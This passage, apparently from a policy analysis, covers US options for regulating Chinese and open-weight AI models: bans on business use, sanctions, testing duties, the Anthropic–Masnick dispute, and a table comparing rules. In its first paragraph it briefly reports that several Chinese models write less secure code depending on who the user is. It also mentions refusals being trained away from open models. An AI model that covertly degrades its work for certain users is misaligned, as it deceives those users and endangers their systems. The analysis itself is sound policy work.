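This reasoning applies well to a Chinese company's hosted service, which receives users' questions and files, but poorly to downloaded weights. A bank that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines sends nothing to Moonshot unless somebody connects the model to an outside service. To restrict downloaded weights, the government would need another interest, such as guarding against hidden flaws. The Manhattan Institute says that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is, which could justify keeping them out of sensitive systems.

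A ban on business use would therefore be easier to defend than a ban on downloads. The government has the most freedom when it sets terms for its own contractors. It could also justify a rule for power companies or banks as a way to secure their systems, while leaving researchers and private citizens free to study the model. But such a rule addresses espionage and dependence on China. It does not address catastrophic misuse, because someone planning an attack will not obey a rule about corporate software.

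In July, according to Lawfare, the administration was considering broader measures, including putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts what a foreign company can buy from American suppliers, and an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Like the TikTok law, the order would apply to intermediaries. Sanctions could face a further obstacle because the statute behind most of them does not let the president block imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they halted an earlier attempt to restrict TikTok, but no court appears to have decided whether model weights qualify.

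*Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes applying the same mandatory safety tests to Chinese models as to any others. This would avoid singling out foreign ideas and address the misuse risk more directly than a ban on business use would.

### A ban under another name?

Critics say that narrow rules can add up to a prohibition. The dispute peaked in July 2026 over the industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days after it came out, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He instead supported keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

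In Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Masnick charges in the headline that Anthropic "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He compares the campaign against Chinese models to the one against TikTok. He regards distillation as learning from another model's answers, not theft, and predicts that restrictions would lead the world's programmers to build on foreign tools. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that Sacks and other critics called the scrutiny of open models regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect large companies from competitors.

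Anthropic sells access to closed models and has published no open ones, so it would gain if its open rivals faced higher costs. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

Amodei's argument partly answers the charge of protectionism. He opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese models, even though the ban would have helped Anthropic, because the people he worries about "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also gave a reason to doubt the industry letter. In biology, he wrote, attackers might quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to respond. Testing a model before release could show whether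 it makes such an attack more likely.

Masnick has a stronger case on the chip and distillation measures. Both are meant to hold back the Chinese companies that now produce the best open models. If they worked, people would have fewer strong models to download, even though neither measure forbids anyone to publish.

Whether the testing duty amounts to a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei's statement leaves open. If the law only required a report, developers could still publish the model. If it barred any model whose refusals someone could train away, every current open model would fail. A third version could bar only models that, after tampering, give novices at least a set amount of extra help. Weaker models would pass, and so might strong ones whose developers had filtered the training data well. This third rule would still restrict publication, and its supporters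 should defend it as a restriction, since a judge would treat it as one whatever it was called.

Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work. A testing requirement that applied only in the United States would raise costs for American open-weight developers while leaving the Chinese weights online, which is close to the outcome Masnick predicts.

### The rules compared

The last column assumes that a court might treat weights as speech.

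| Rule | Protection regained | What it cannot restore | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report tests after adversarial fine-tuning | Test results that hold for modified copies | Any control over the release | Low; a challenge to compelled speech |
| Filter training data | A lasting safeguard in the weights, mainly for biology | Protection when users supply documents; most cyber safeguards | Low to medium; higher if it applies only to models meant for publication |
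| Staged release with a fixed wait | Patching, monitoring and withdrawal before the upload | All of these after the upload | Medium; a short restraint on publication |
| Liability for release | More care beforehand; some compensation | Control of the file | Medium for carelessness, lower for recklessness |
| Duties on people who distribute stripped models | Refusals, for people who cannot remove them | Protection from skilled attackers | Medium; *Corley* helps the government |
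| Duties on companies that run models for customers | Filters, monitoring, bans and incident reports for those customers | Protection on private machines | Low if it targets conduct; higher if it dictates answers |
| Identity checks by companies that rent machines | A record of who rented the hardware | Knowledge of what runs on it | Low |
| Removal duties on repositories | Slower spread | Recall of existing copies | Medium to high; Section 230 limits state laws |
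| Export controls on chips | Slower training of foreign models | Control of published models | Very low |
| Antitrust safe harbour | Independent tests for labs that join | Coverage of everyone else | Low; the scheme is voluntary |
| Ban on downloading foreign models | Some delay for casual users | Protection from determined attackers | High; *Lamont* |
| Ban on business use of foreign models | Protection against espionage and hidden flaws | Protection from misuse | Low for contractors, medium for other companies |
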